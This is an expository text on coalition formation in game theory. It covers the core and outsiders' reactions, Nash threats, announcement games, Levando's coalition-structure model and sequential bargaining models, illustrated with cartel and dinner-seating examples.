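Coalition-proof equilibrium and equilibrium binding agreements allow a deviating group to lose members only when those members break away without involving outsiders. But an outsider may also tempt a member to leave. Platt (2008), in *Spoilers, Blocking Coalitions, and the Core*, studies outsiders who would lose from a deviation and can prevent it this way.

In his example, a player alone gets 0. Players 1 and 2 can form a pair and get up to 2 each, and so can players 1 and 3. Players 2 and 3 can get up to 3 each. All three together can share 6, with no player getting more than 4. The current agreement gives 1 to player 1, 4 to player 2 and 1 to player 3. It is not in the core, because players 1 and 3 could form a pair and get 2 each.

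This deviation would leave player 2 with nothing. Player 2 would therefore offer player 3 a payoff of 3 to form a pair with them instead, and player 3 would accept. Player 1 foresees getting nothing as a result, and so does not propose the deviation. Player 2 keeps the payoff of 4 without having to make the offer.

Platt obtains this result in a bargaining game designed by Roger Lagunoff. The players take turns naming a coalition and a division, and a coalition forms if all its members name the same one. If any coalition forms, the players outside every new coalition are on their own. If none forms, the current agreement stands. Lagunoff had claimed that the current agreement would survive only if it was in the core. In Platt's example, when the players move in numerical order, the only equilibrium outcome is the agreement outside the core, which contradicts Lagunoff's claim.

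Platt concludes that a game meant to produce exactly the core must either stop outsiders from interfering with a proposed coalition or ensure that the coalition's departure does not hurt them. A modeller who uses the core to predict real negotiations therefore needs a reason to think one of these conditions holds.

### Threats as part of the model

Player 2's counteroffer deters the deviation because player 2 would actually make it. Some models also include threats that a player would prefer not to carry out. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends Nash's theory of bargaining to cover threats. Each player first chooses what they will do if the talks fail, and the two then bargain with these threats in place.

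When players can transfer payoff, each receives what they would get if both threats were carried out, plus half of what an agreement adds. In the market with two firms and a joint profit of 36, a firm therefore receives

18 + ½ × (its own profit under the threats − its rival's profit under the threats).

Each firm wants a threat that would hurt its rival more than itself. Threatening to produce 6 is each firm's best choice, whatever its rival threatens. If one firm does this while the other threatens to produce 4, they would earn 12 and 8 by carrying out their threats, so they settle on 20 and 16. If both threaten to produce 6, carrying out the threats would lower the price to the unit cost and both would earn nothing, but they settle on 18 each.

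If the talks failed, neither firm would want to carry out its threat. If its rival produces 6, a firm earns 9 by producing 3 and nothing by producing 6. Nash's threats therefore work only if something forces the players to carry them out. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) apply similar reasoning to repeated games in which two players can sign contracts, and find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there.

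*Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* extends the approach to more players by having every set of players choose a joint threat. With transferable utility, two axioms then determine a unique settlement closely related to the Shapley value.

Levando objects to using threats as the basic element of a theory of coalitions. Players who make a joint threat may harm one another, and other players may benefit from the threat without wanting to join the players making it. A credible threat may also require many small players who belong to different coalitions and have their own reasons not to unite. Levando does not give a worked example, but the three-firm market illustrates the first two points. Two firms that flood the market to punish a departing rival earn nothing. Either could cut its output from 4 to 2 and earn 4, leaving its partner to continue the punishment. Customers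 would pay 2 instead of the cartel's price of 8, but they have no reason to join firms that are trying to restore the cartel.

Credibility tests work well when a threat would harm the players making it. Flooding the market is not a coalition-proof equilibrium, because each firm would abandon it. It cannot support an equilibrium binding agreement either, because that requires every coalition in the resulting structure to choose its best response to the others.

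These tests handle bystanders less well. Under coalition-proofness and equilibrium binding agreements, bystanders cannot join a deviation after it has begun. A farsighted chain can include their later moves, though, and a partition function can include their gains if the modeller counts them as players.

The question of when many small players with conflicting interests would manage to unite remains largely open, and neither coalition-proof equilibrium nor equilibrium binding agreements answers it. The former assumes that any group can plan a first deviation without difficulty, however scattered its members are, while the latter rules out any joint action by players in different coalitions.

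*Cooperative Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler test of whether the outsiders' response is credible. A departing coalition has to gain only against the responses that leave the outsiders no worse off than under the original agreement. This excludes the flood, but in the cartel it can exclude too much. Once a firm has left and is producing 4, the other two can earn at most 16 between them, compared with 24 before. Every response leaves them worse off, so the departing firm could ignore every response, including the sensible one of competing with it.

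## Writing the negotiation as one simultaneous choice

In the core and the tests derived from it, a coalition acts as a unit, whereas announcement games start with individual players. All players simultaneously name the group they want to join, and a fixed rule turns their announcements into a coalition structure. Currarini and Marini (2014), in *Coalitional Approaches to Collusive Agreements in Oligopoly Games*, describe a two-stage process in which players form coalitions and the coalitions then compete. The profits calculated earlier for the three-firm market already account for the competition stage, so only the announcements remain to be analysed.

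### Two rules for forming coalitions

The gamma and delta assumptions of Hart and Kurz come from games of this kind. Under the gamma rule, a coalition forms only if every member names it, while the delta rule groups together the players who name the same coalition.

In an example from Marini (2009), *Games of Coalition and Network Formation*, players 1 and 2 each name the coalition of all three players, while player 3 names only itself. The gamma rule leaves each player in a coalition of one. The delta rule puts players 1 and 2 in a pair, although neither named a pair.

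The modeller has to fix in advance how a coalition divides its proceeds, because the announcements don't determine it. Hart and Kurz used a version of the Shapley value adapted to a given coalition structure. In the three-firm market, the firms in a coalition again share its profit equally.

### The three-firm market under both rules

Each firm can name only itself, itself and one rival, or all three firms. The table compares what a firm gets in each position with what it would get by naming only itself.

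| Firm's position | Current profit | Profit after leaving, gamma rule | Profit after leaving, delta rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the full cartel | 12 | 9 | 16 |
| In a pair | 8 | 9 | 9 |

Under the gamma rule, the full cartel is a Nash equilibrium, because a firm that leaves breaks up the whole cartel and loses 3. Complete separation, where every firm names only itself, is also a Nash equilibrium, because no firm can form a coalition by changing only its own announcement. A pair is not an equilibrium, since either member would gain by leaving.

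Under the delta rule, a firm that leaves the cartel faces a pair and gains 4, so only complete separation is an equilibrium.

There are 64 possible combinations of announcements. Under the gamma rule, 43 of them are Nash equilibria, one producing the cartel and 42 producing separation. Under the delta rule, the same 42 are the only equilibria. Letting firms randomise adds no other coalition structures under either rule.

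The difference persists with more firms. Under the gamma rule, the full cartel is an equilibrium however many firms there are. Under the delta rule, suppose there are m coalitions and a firm belongs to one with s members. Leaving adds one coalition to the market, so the firm gains if

144/(m + 2)² > 144/(s(m + 1)²).

With three or more firms in the market, this holds for every coalition of two or more, so no coalition lasts.

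The two games have the same players, announcements and payoffs. They differ only in what happens to a firm's partners when the firm changes its announcement, which is what a reaction assumption specifies. A modeller who uses an announcement game therefore still makes a reaction assumption, as part of the formation rule.

The rule can also cover timing. In Currarini and Marini's model, each firm announces both a coalition and one of two dates for setting its output. If all three firms name the full cartel and the earlier date, then under a unanimity rule a firm that leaves earns 9 if it keeps to the earlier date and 4 if it waits. If they all name the later date instead, a firm that leaves can set its output first. It produces 6, the other two respond with 2 each, and it earns 12. This equals its share of the cartel's profit, so a firm that can move first loses nothing by leaving.

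### Why nobody joining remains an equilibrium

If everyone names only themselves, no single player can change the outcome under either rule. Complete separation is therefore a Nash equilibrium whatever the payoffs are, even if everyone would be far better off in the grand coalition. An announcement game of this kind always has an equilibrium, but that alone doesn't help predict which coalitions will form.

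A modeller can sometimes exclude separation by assuming that players avoid weakly dominated announcements. An announcement is weakly dominated if another one never gives the player less and sometimes gives more. Under the gamma rule, naming all three firms weakly dominates every other announcement. If the other two firms also name all three, the firm gets 12 instead of 9. Otherwise it does at least as well as with any other announcement. The assumption therefore leaves only the full cartel. Under the delta rule, it leaves only separation, because naming only itself is a firm's weakly dominant announcement.

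Hart and Kurz instead use strong Nash equilibrium to select among outcomes. Marini finds that in this market only the full cartel is a strong Nash equilibrium under the gamma rule, and no outcome is one under the delta rule. Abe gives a four-player example with no strong Nash equilibrium under either rule. Each player gets 4 when all are separate and 5 when they form two pairs, but a player who then leaves a partner gets 6.

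Looking only at single departures can also make a large coalition seem more secure than it is. Marini describes research alliances in which each extra partner lowers a member's unit cost by 1, while the members still compete in the market. Suppose there are eight firms, the price falls by 1 for each unit sold, and the price at zero output is 38 above a lone firm's unit cost. If all eight join, each earns 25. Under the gamma rule, a firm that leaves breaks up the alliance and earns 17.8, so the full alliance is a Nash equilibrium. But if six firms left together and formed their own alliance, they would earn 34.7 each, because their two former partners would lose all the savings while their own costs would rise only slightly.

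### Levando's model

In Hart and Kurz's game, players name only their own coalition. Levando has them name a whole coalition structure, because a player may care how the others are grouped. His model also includes what people do once the groups have formed. The construction has six steps:

1. The modeller lists the players and chooses a maximum coalition size, K.
2. The permitted structures are all divisions of the players into coalitions with at most K members. With three players, there is one permitted structure when K is 1, four when K is 2, and five when K is 3.
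3. For each permitted structure, each player has a finite list of actions. A strategy names a structure and an action to take in it.
4. A formation rule assigns one coalition structure to every combination of strategies. It settles conflicts, such as one player wanting a pair and the other wanting to be alone.
5. Each player has a payoff for every combination of actions in every structure that can form.
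6. An equilibrium is a choice of strategies, possibly randomised, from which no player gains by changing only their own.

The game is much larger when each player names a whole coalition structure instead of a single coalition. With ten players and no limit on coalition size, a player chooses among 512 coalitions in Hart and Kurz's game and among 115,975 structures in Levando's, where each structure has its own list of actions.

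Levando proves that every such game has an equilibrium. Once the modeller fixes the formation rule, each combination of strategies gives every player a definite payoff. With finitely many players and strategies, the model is an ordinary finite game, and Nash had already proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise.

Nash's 1951 proof starts with any set of randomised strategies and shifts each player's probabilities towards strategies that would do better against the other players' current ones. The shift is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some set of strategies unchanged. That set is an equilibrium, because no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Levando describes his result as "just an expansion of Nash theorem", and he presents the new class of games, rather than the proof, as his contribution.

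### The extended Prisoner's Dilemma

Levando illustrates the model with two players who each choose a low or high level of activity. Each gets 0 if both choose low and −2 if both choose high. If only one chooses high, that player gets 3 and the other gets −5. Each player also chooses whether to be together or apart, and they are together only if both choose to be.

Each cell gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's, and the resulting structure. The Nash equilibria are in bold.

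| Player 1's choice | Player 2: low, apart | Player 2: high, apart | Player 2: low, together | Player 2: high, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, apart | 0, 0; apart | −5, 3; apart | 0, 0; apart | −5, 3; apart |
| High, apart | 3, −5; apart | **−2, −2; apart** | 3, −5; apart | **−2, −2; apart** |
| Low, together | 0, 0; apart | −5, 3; apart | 0, 0; together | −5, 3; together |
| High, together | 3, −5; apart | **−2, −2; apart** | 3, −5; together | **−2, −2; together** |

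The payoffs 0, 0 appear in four cells, three with the players apart and one with them together. Levando concludes that someone who sees only the payoffs cannot tell whether the players belong to the same coalition. The word "cooperation" can refer to mutual restraint or to group membership, which are different things.

The example shows that players can belong to the same coalition without cooperating, but it assumes that membership has no effect on payoffs. A coalition here is also weaker than one in Ray and Vohra's models, where members sign a binding agreement. If joining committed both players to the low activity, they would get 0 each by joining and −2 each by staying apart. In Levando's game, members still choose their own activity, so joining doesn't help them avoid the dilemma.

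Levando's 2021 version gives the players a ¾ probability of being apart and a ¼ probability of being together, the odds that result if each tosses a coin to choose between the two options. But neither player cares about membership in this game, so any other odds would also be consistent with equilibrium.

Levando next gives both players a small bonus for being together and says that only one equilibrium remains, in which both choose to be together and high. But the outcome in which both choose to be apart and high is also still an equilibrium, because neither player can get the bonus by switching alone when the other has not agreed. Excluding it requires an extra assumption, for example that players avoid weakly dominated strategies.

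### One player's change at a time

Levando says that his model needs no assumption about how many players deviate. In the 2017 version, he states the equilibrium condition for every group of up to K players and every player i in the group:

EUᵢ(σᵢ*, σ₋ᵢ*) ≥ EUᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ*).

Here EUᵢ is player i's expected payoff, σᵢ* is that player's equilibrium strategy, σ₋ᵢ* is everyone else's, and σᵢ is any alternative for player i. Only player i's strategy changes between the two sides. The other members of the group keep their equilibrium strategies, so the test does not involve the group. This is Nash's condition applied to a larger game, and the 2021 version omits the groups from the definition.

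Testing joint deviations would mean changing several strategies on the right-hand side, and Nash's theorem would no longer guarantee an equilibrium. In the three-firm market under the delta rule, no equilibrium withstands joint deviations, because the only Nash equilibrium is separation and all three firms would gain by naming the cartel together. *Existence of Multilateral Nash equilibria for families of games* (2026) treats equilibria that withstand changes by several players as a separate concept with its own existence conditions, which include Nash's as the case where only one player deviates.

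One of Levando's examples shows why the distinction matters. Ann and Bob choose between boxing and opera, and each gets a bonus ε for going out together. If both choose boxing, Ann gets 2 + ε and Bob gets 1 + ε. If both choose opera, the payoffs are reversed. If they disagree, each gets only ε. Levando argues that only a randomised equilibrium survives when both can deviate at once.

But going to boxing together is a Nash equilibrium, and no joint change would benefit both players. The same is true of opera. In the randomised equilibrium, each player chooses their preferred event two-thirds of the time and gets ⅔ + ε on average. Both would do better if they agreed on either event, so allowing joint deviations eliminates the randomised equilibrium and keeps the other two.

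### The corporate dinner

Levando's main example of externalities has four players: a company's president (A), the senior vice-president (B), and two other vice-presidents (C and D). Each names a seating plan for dinner, and a table forms only if everyone at it has agreed. B, C and D all want to eat with A, who wants to eat only with B. Every player also prefers the people at other tables to eat separately, so that they cannot exchange rumours.

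| Seating | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B, C alone, D alone | 10 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| A with B, C with D | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| A with C, B with D | 3 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| A with C, B alone, D alone | 3 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| A with D, B with C | 3 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A with D, B alone, C alone | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Any other seating | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Levando says that the only equilibrium seating is A with B and C with D. He reasons that C and D know they cannot eat with A, so they sit together and get 5 each instead of 3.

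However, suppose all four name the seating in which C and D eat alone. If C names a table with D instead, that table does not form because D has not agreed to it, so C still gets 3. The same applies to D. A or B would drop from 10 to 0 by leaving their table. Nobody gains by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium too.

The other seatings in the table's first six rows are also equilibria when all four name them. This is true even of the seating with A and C together, because A gets 3 there and would get 0 by refusing to sit with C. Everyone eating alone is another equilibrium, although A and B could get 10 each by agreeing to share a table.

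Assuming that players avoid weakly dominated strategies does not rule out the seating in which A and B eat together while C and D eat alone. That seating also arises if A and B name a table together while C and D each name a table with A. Neither C nor D can then gain by changing only their own choice, and naming a table with A is not weakly dominated, because it is the only way to get 10 if A agrees. The assumption also does not rule out the seating in which A eats with C and B eats with D.

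Allowing joint deviations rules out every seating except the one Levando predicts. C and D would leave the first seating together, and A and B would leave any seating that separates them. No group of any size can make all its members better off by deviating from Levando's seating. He presents his equilibrium as different from strong Nash equilibrium, but in this game strong Nash equilibrium is what rules out the other seatings.

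Levando also adds up the payoffs at each table and says that the corresponding cooperative game has an empty core. But A and B together get 20 if C and D eat separately and 16 if C and D eat together. As in the three-firm market, the core is undefined until the modeller assumes how the players outside a coalition react to it.

If the grand coalition has to sit at one table, it is worth 0, and A and B can easily block it. Suppose instead that the four can agree on any seating and compensate one another, so they have up to 26 to divide. A group that leaves may also sit at more than one table. If outsiders then eat alone, the groups can obtain the following amounts:

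- A and B can obtain 20.
- A and either C or D can obtain 13.
- A, B and either C or D can obtain 23.
- A, C and D can obtain 16.
- Every other group smaller than all four obtains 0.

Payoffs of 10, 10, 3 and 3 give every group at least this much, so the core is not empty.

If outsiders stay together instead, C and D can count on 10 between them. But A, B and C can still obtain 23, which leaves at most 3 of the 26 for D, and by the same reasoning at most 3 for C. C and D would then get at most 6 together, which is less than 10, so the core is empty. Whether Levando's conclusion is correct therefore depends on how outsiders are assumed to react.

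*Formation of coalition structures as a non-cooperative game 2* (Levando, 2016) uses the same game, but everyone's payoff in the last row is 1 instead of 0. This does not affect any of these results.

### The stag hunt

Levando's stag hunt has two hunters who, as before, hunt together only if both choose to. A hunter who goes alone gets 8 by hunting a hare and 0 by hunting a stag. If they go together, each gets 100 if both hunt the stag and 4 if both hunt a hare.

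When K is 1, the hunters must hunt separately, and each gets 8. When K is 2, hunting the stag together becomes an equilibrium. Levando offers this as an answer to a problem Aumann raised in 1990, when he used a stag hunt to argue that a Nash equilibrium need not be self-enforcing.

The larger game makes the stag hunt possible, but separate hare hunting is still an equilibrium. If one hunter has chosen to hunt a hare alone, the other gets 0 by choosing the joint stag hunt, because the partnership does not form and a lone hunter cannot catch a stag. Choosing the joint hunt is worthwhile only if the other hunter is at least 8% likely to choose it too. Weak dominance does not rule out separate hunting, because choosing the joint hunt can leave a hunter 8 worse off than hunting a hare alone. Both hunters would gain by switching to the joint hunt together, but Levando's equilibrium condition does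 not test for joint changes.

This also affects how Levando measures stability. He proposes raising K to find the largest value at which the original equilibrium still holds. Raising K from 1 to 2 adds the stag hunt as a second equilibrium, and hare hunting remains an equilibrium too. Levando instead interprets the change as the stag hunt replacing hare hunting.

Under a unanimity rule, raising K, the maximum coalition size, never lets a player gain by deviating alone from an existing equilibrium, provided the actions and payoffs in the old structures stay the same. The only new strategies are proposals for larger coalitions, which nobody else has agreed to. Whether an outcome passes Levando's test therefore depends on which equilibrium the modeller compares it with.

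### What the model can represent

Levando's approach makes it easier to describe situations that a characteristic function cannot. Each player's payoff can depend on the actions of everyone in the game, including people in other coalitions, and the outcome can contain several coalitions at once. The modeller doesn't need to assume transferable utility or superadditivity. The model also allows for externalities and for inefficient outcomes in which the grand coalition does not form. Levando cites a complaint by the economist Eric Maskin that most economic applications involve both.

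The dinner game also specifies individual payoffs. It gives C and D 5 each, whereas knowing only that they are worth 10 together does not show how they would divide it. But the modeller sets that division, and the players cannot negotiate another. When C and D sit together, they gain 4 in total and A and B lose 4. A and B might want to pay them to eat separately, but the game has no move for offering this.

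The model also needs a fixed list of players and a formation rule that everyone knows. Levando attributes the rule to social norms, customs or force, but leaves its origin open. The existence theorem applies whichever rule the modeller chooses, but the predictions can change completely, as they do for the three firms when the delta rule replaces the gamma rule.

An equilibrium in this model can also produce different coalition structures by chance. In Levando's lunch game, four identical colleagues each want to eat with one other person while the remaining two eat separately. If exactly one pair forms, its members get 10 each and the others get 3 each. If two pairs form or everyone eats alone, everyone gets 3.

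If all four people name the same plan with one pair, nobody can gain by changing their own choice, so this game has an equilibrium without randomisation, although Levando says it has none. It also has the equilibrium he describes, in which each person chooses one of the other three as a partner at random.

In that equilibrium, exactly one pair forms with probability 16/27, two pairs form with probability 1/27, and everyone eats alone with probability 10/27. Each person gets about 5.1 on average, compared with 6.5 if the four agreed in advance to form one pair chosen at random. The average is lower mainly because they choose at the same time and often fail to pick each other. Someone who could invite a colleague and wait for an answer would avoid this problem, but modelling invitations requires a game in which players make proposals in sequence.

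## Writing the negotiation as a sequence of proposals

In a proposal game, one player proposes a coalition and a division of its worth, and the invited players accept or refuse in turn. If they all accept, the coalition forms. If anyone refuses, time passes before the next proposal, and every later agreement is worth less. Perry and Reny (1992) point out in *A Noncooperative View of Coalition Formation and the Core* that the usual story behind the core involves offers and counteroffers, although the core does not model them.

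### Two players dividing a sum

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) analyses two players who must agree on how to divide 1 unit. Player 1 makes the first offer. If player 2 refuses, player 2 makes the next offer, and they alternate until one accepts. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a payoff by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. Patient players have a δ close to 1.

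Nash equilibrium allows almost any division. Suppose the discount factor δ is 0.9, and player 2 plans to demand a share of 0.9 in every round and refuse anything less. Player 1 can then do no better than offer 0.9. But player 2's threat is not credible, because if player 1 offered 0.85, player 2 would do better to accept it than to wait a round for 0.9, which is worth only 0.81 now. Rubinstein therefore used subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game, including points the players never reach.

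Only one division passes this test. Let H be the most and L the least that a proposer can get in any such equilibrium. A player who refuses becomes the proposer one round later, so refusing is worth between δL and δH now. The current proposer can therefore get at most 1 − δL and is sure of at least 1 − δH:

H ≤ 1 − δL, L ≥ 1 − δH.

Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives H − L ≤ δ(H − L), which is possible only if H and L are equal. If x is their common value, then x = 1 − δx, so

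the proposer gets 1/(1 + δ) and the responder gets δ/(1 + δ).

When δ is 0.9, player 1 offers 0.474 and keeps 0.526, and player 2 accepts at once. When δ is 0.99, player 1 offers 0.497 and keeps 0.503. The advantage of proposing first shrinks toward zero as the players become more patient.

This result depends on how delay hurts the players. Rubinstein also considered players who lose a fixed amount each round instead of discounting. If player 1 loses less per round than player 2, player 1 gets everything.

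### Inviting a coalition

With three or more players, subgame perfection no longer gives a single answer. Ray extends an argument by Herrero and Shaked to show that any division can be an equilibrium outcome if everyone must agree and δ is greater than 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of players.

For example, three players with a δ of 0.9 might all expect player 1 to get the whole unit. If player 2 proposes something else, at least one of the two responders is offered no more than a half. That responder does better to refuse, because under the players' strategies their reward is the whole unit in the next round, which is worth 0.9 now. Player 2 therefore gains nothing from the proposal. The same kind of reward can support any other division, including one that wastes part of the money.

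Most models of coalition bargaining avoid this problem by considering only stationary strategies, which depend only on the current situation. A player may respond to the current offer, the players who remain and the coalitions that have formed, but may not reward someone for having refused an earlier offer. Ray and Vohra admit that they have no logically convincing reason to exclude the other equilibria, but defend stationary behaviour as a natural case to study.

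In *A Noncooperative Theory of Coalitional Bargaining* (Chatterjee, Dutta and colleagues, 1993), a proposer can invite any coalition, and the first player to refuse makes the next proposal. In the majority game, where any two of three players can take the whole unit, the proposer invites one other player and they divide it as the two players in Rubinstein's model would. The third player gets nothing and cannot break up the pair with a better offer, because the pair's agreement is permanent.

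Chatterjee and colleagues found that agreement may come late, and that coalitions may be too small to produce the highest total. Ray and Vohra give an example of the second problem in which players 1 and 2 can obtain 3 together, all three players can obtain 4, and every other coalition obtains nothing.

Let δ be 0.9. If players 1 and 2 bargain without player 3, the proposer gets 3/1.9, or 1.58, and the other gets 1.42. If player 3 makes the first proposal, it has to offer each of them 1.42, which leaves 1.16 for player 3. Player 3 would therefore refuse any offer below 0.9 × 1.16, or 1.04. When player 1 or 2 proposes first, including player 3 would add 1 to the total, but the proposer would have to give player 3 at least 1.04. So players 1 and 2 form a coalition without player 3, and the total is 3 instead of 4.

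When players reach an efficient agreement without delay in models of this kind, the payoffs can approach the core. If player 3 proposes first in this example, the payoffs approach 1.5, 1.5 and 1 as δ approaches 1, and no coalition could block that division. Chatterjee and colleagues proved more generally that efficient stationary payoffs converge to a point in the core. They also proved that an efficient equilibrium exists if the game is strictly convex and the players are patient enough.

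Okada changed the rules so that each proposer is chosen at random. According to Ray and Vohra, this eliminates delay in superadditive games with transferable utility. Kawamori's *Noncooperative Coalitional Bargaining with Generalized Selection of Proposers* (2006) treats this rule and the earlier one as extreme cases of a model in which each player's chance of proposing next depends on who last rejected a proposal.

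### Letting the outsiders bargain too

Chatterjee and colleagues used a characteristic function, so a coalition's members did not need to know what outsiders would do after it formed. Bloch (1996), in *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division*, extended this kind of bargaining to games with externalities. He objected that existing stability tests relied on ad hoc assumptions about outsiders, and that coalitions in those tests considered only the outsiders' immediate reaction.

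In Bloch's game, players propose coalitions but do not negotiate shares, because a fixed rule divides each coalition's worth. Players who form a coalition leave the negotiation for good, and those who remain keep making proposals. There is no discounting, but players who never agree get nothing.

Ray and Vohra also let the players negotiate their shares. A coalition's worth may be unknown when its members sign, because it depends on coalitions that have not formed yet. A proposal therefore specifies a division for every possible outcome. In a market with six firms, for example, two firms that form a pair would agree how to share 16 if the other four stayed together, and how to share 4 if those four separated.

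The equilibrium now determines how the outsiders react, so the modeller does not have to assume that they will flood the market, separate or stay together. When a firm leaves, the remaining firms play a smaller bargaining game, in which subgame perfection requires each of them to act in its own interest. The departing firm can work out the result before it leaves.

Bloch points out that this can make leaving easier, because coalitions that have already formed cannot reorganise in response. It can also make leaving harder, because players cannot deviate as a group and have to consider the whole sequence of later moves. In his five-player example, the outcome of the bargaining game is not stable under the alpha assumption, and bargaining cannot produce any outcome that is.

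The model still assumes that firms choose their outputs only after every coalition has formed, and that these outputs are a Nash equilibrium between the coalitions. A firm that leaves commits to staying out but not to an output, so it can earn at most 16 here, compared with 18 in Okada's Nash core, where it could fix its output first.

Neither model guarantees a simple equilibrium in every game. Bloch's game always has a subgame perfect equilibrium but may have no stationary one. Ray and Vohra prove that theirs always has a stationary equilibrium if proposers are allowed to choose at random which coalition to invite.

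### Ray and Vohra's algorithm

Ray and Vohra found a short way to calculate the outcome when all players are alike, so that a coalition's worth depends only on its size and the sizes of the others. The calculation works backwards:

1. If only one player remains, that player forms a coalition alone.
2. If more players remain, consider each size that the next coalition could have. The results for smaller numbers of remaining players show which coalitions would form after it.
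3. Divide the coalition's worth in the resulting coalition structure by its number of members. The size with the highest average forms next. If several sizes have the same average, choose the largest.
4. Repeat this for larger numbers of remaining players until the calculation reaches the start of the negotiation, then follow the choices forward.

The average matters because anyone who refuses can make the next proposal. Let a be the payoff a proposer expects. Each responder can get a by refusing and proposing one round later, so each has to receive δa now. If a coalition of t players has worth V, the proposer keeps what is left after paying the other t − 1 members:

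a = V − (t − 1)δa, so a = V/(1 + (t − 1)δ).

As δ approaches 1, this approaches V/t, the average worth per member. A patient proposer therefore chooses the coalition with the highest average, even when a larger one would produce more in total. Bloch assumes equal shares in symmetric games, whereas in Ray and Vohra's model the bargaining produces nearly equal shares.

### Three firms

With m coalitions in the market, each coalition earns 144/(m + 1)². If the first proposer stands alone, the other two firms separate, as before, and it gets 9. A pair would give each member 8, and the full cartel gives each firm 12, so all three firms collude. With a δ of 0.9, the proposer gets 36/2.8, or about 12.9, and the other two get about 11.6 each.

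### Six firms

After one of six firms chooses to stand alone, the remaining five can earn 16 in total, or 3.2 each, by staying together. If another firm left, the remaining four would get 2.25 each as a cartel but 2.94 each by separating. So they would separate, and the second firm to leave would also get 2.94. Smaller cartels among the five would give their members even less, so all five stay together.

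The first proposer can use this result to compare all its options.

| Size of the first coalition | What the remaining firms do | Worth of the first coalition | Average per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five stay together | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | Four stay together | 16 | 8 |
| 3 | Three separate | 5.76 | 1.92 |
| 4 | Two separate | 9 | 2.25 |
| 5 | One is alone | 16 | 3.2 |
| 6 | None remain | 36 | 6 |

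The first proposer stands alone and earns 16. The other five collude and earn about 3.2 each. Total profit is 32, although the six could have earned 36 together.

The gamma core gives a different prediction because it assumes that the five abandoned firms separate. A firm that leaves the full cartel then earns 144/49, or 2.94, and larger groups that leave earn at most 3.2 per member, so an equal split of 6 each is in the gamma core. But the five abandoned firms would each earn 3.2 by staying together and only 2.94 by separating. Gamma correctly predicts how the remaining firms react when one of three leaves, but delta, which assumes they stay together, is correct for six. The bargaining model derives both reactions from the firms' profits.

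A contract could make all six firms better off than in this equilibrium, for example by giving the lone firm 17 and the others 3.8 each. But before any firm has left, a firm offered 3.8 can refuse, become the next proposer and stand alone for 16. The first proposer cannot pay the five other firms enough to give up this option, so it stands alone itself. The others cannot then bring it back, because the model treats its departure as permanent.

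Ray attributes the inefficiency to these possible counteroffers. A proposer has to share the gain from a larger coalition with everyone who could refuse, so the proposer's most profitable proposal may not produce the highest total payoff. He also notes that an inefficient outcome in a symmetric game must give players unequal payoffs. If all players received the same low payoff, a proposer could offer everyone an equal share of the grand coalition's larger worth.

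### Larger markets

The same calculation works for any number of identical firms. After L firms have chosen to stand alone, another can profitably leave if the firms remaining in the cartel will stay together. They will if there are at least (L + 2)² of them, because each firm's share of the cartel's profit is then at least what it would earn if they all separated. Firms therefore leave one at a time until the next departure would break up the cartel.

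With three firms, one departure would leave two, fewer than the four needed, so nobody leaves. With six, the first departure leaves five, which is enough. A second departure would leave four, fewer than the nine then needed, so only one firm leaves.

| Firms in the market | Firms standing alone | Firms in the cartel | Profit of each lone firm | Profit of each cartel member | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
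| 4 | 0 | 4 | none | 9 | 36 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 32 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 16 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 16 | 1.78 | 32 |
| 20 | 3 | 17 | 5.76 | 0.34 | 23.04 |
| 100 | 8 | 92 | 1.44 | 0.016 | 12.96 |

Ray and Vohra prove that every stationary equilibrium in this market has the structure the algorithm predicts if the firms are patient enough. With 100 firms, the price is 3.2, which is above the competitive price of 2 and below the monopoly price of 8 that the gamma core predicts.

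Ray argues that the loss from failing to form the grand coalition cannot be too large, because if it were, a proposer could gain by offering everyone an equal share of the full profit. This limit is weak in a large market. With 100 firms, an equal share is only 0.36, so a firm that can earn 1.44 alone has no reason to propose the full cartel, even though the firms together lose almost two-thirds of the possible profit.

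The prediction for five firms also differs from that of Ray and Vohra's equilibrium binding agreements, which produced two pairs and one lone firm because neither pair could split without breaking up the other. In the bargaining game, the first pair to form is permanent. The last two firms can then act separately and earn 5.76 each instead of 4.5, which leaves the first pair with 2.88 per member. No firm therefore proposes a pair, and the four firms remain together.

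### When the algorithm works

The algorithm works only when the players are alike. In the earlier example, where players 1 and 2 could obtain a worth of 3 without player 3, members of the grand coalition received unequal shares however patient they were, so the average worth did not determine what a proposer had to offer. Ray and Vohra also have a method for players who differ, but it may produce several possible coalition structures, and the outcome can depend on who proposes first.

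Average worth must also not rise from one coalition to the next, or players may prefer to wait. Ray and Vohra show this with a five-player example. The possible outcomes are listed below, and all other coalition structures give everyone close to nothing.

| Sizes of the coalitions | Worth of each coalition |
|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 6 and 2 |
| 3 and 2 | 3 and 8 |
| 3, 1 and 1 | 10, almost 0 and almost 0 |
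| 2, 1, 1 and 1 | 0.1, 3, 3 and 3 |

The algorithm predicts a coalition of four, whose members get 1.5 each, followed by a lone player who gets 2. Every player would like to be the lone player. But a player who leaves first gets almost nothing, because three of the remaining four will then form a coalition worth 10. A player can get 2 only by waiting for the other four to agree, and can wait by making offers that are sure to fail.

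The game also has an equilibrium with coalitions of three and two, which the algorithm does not find. Players 4 and 5 make unacceptable offers until the other three form a coalition, then share 8 between themselves. When players are patient, the first three get about 1 each and players 4 and 5 get about 4 each. The algorithm cannot miss an equilibrium in this way when the characteristic function is symmetric, because a later coalition with a higher average payoff could have formed earlier. Nor does it do so in the firms' market, where the lone firms get more than the members of the cartel that forms after them.

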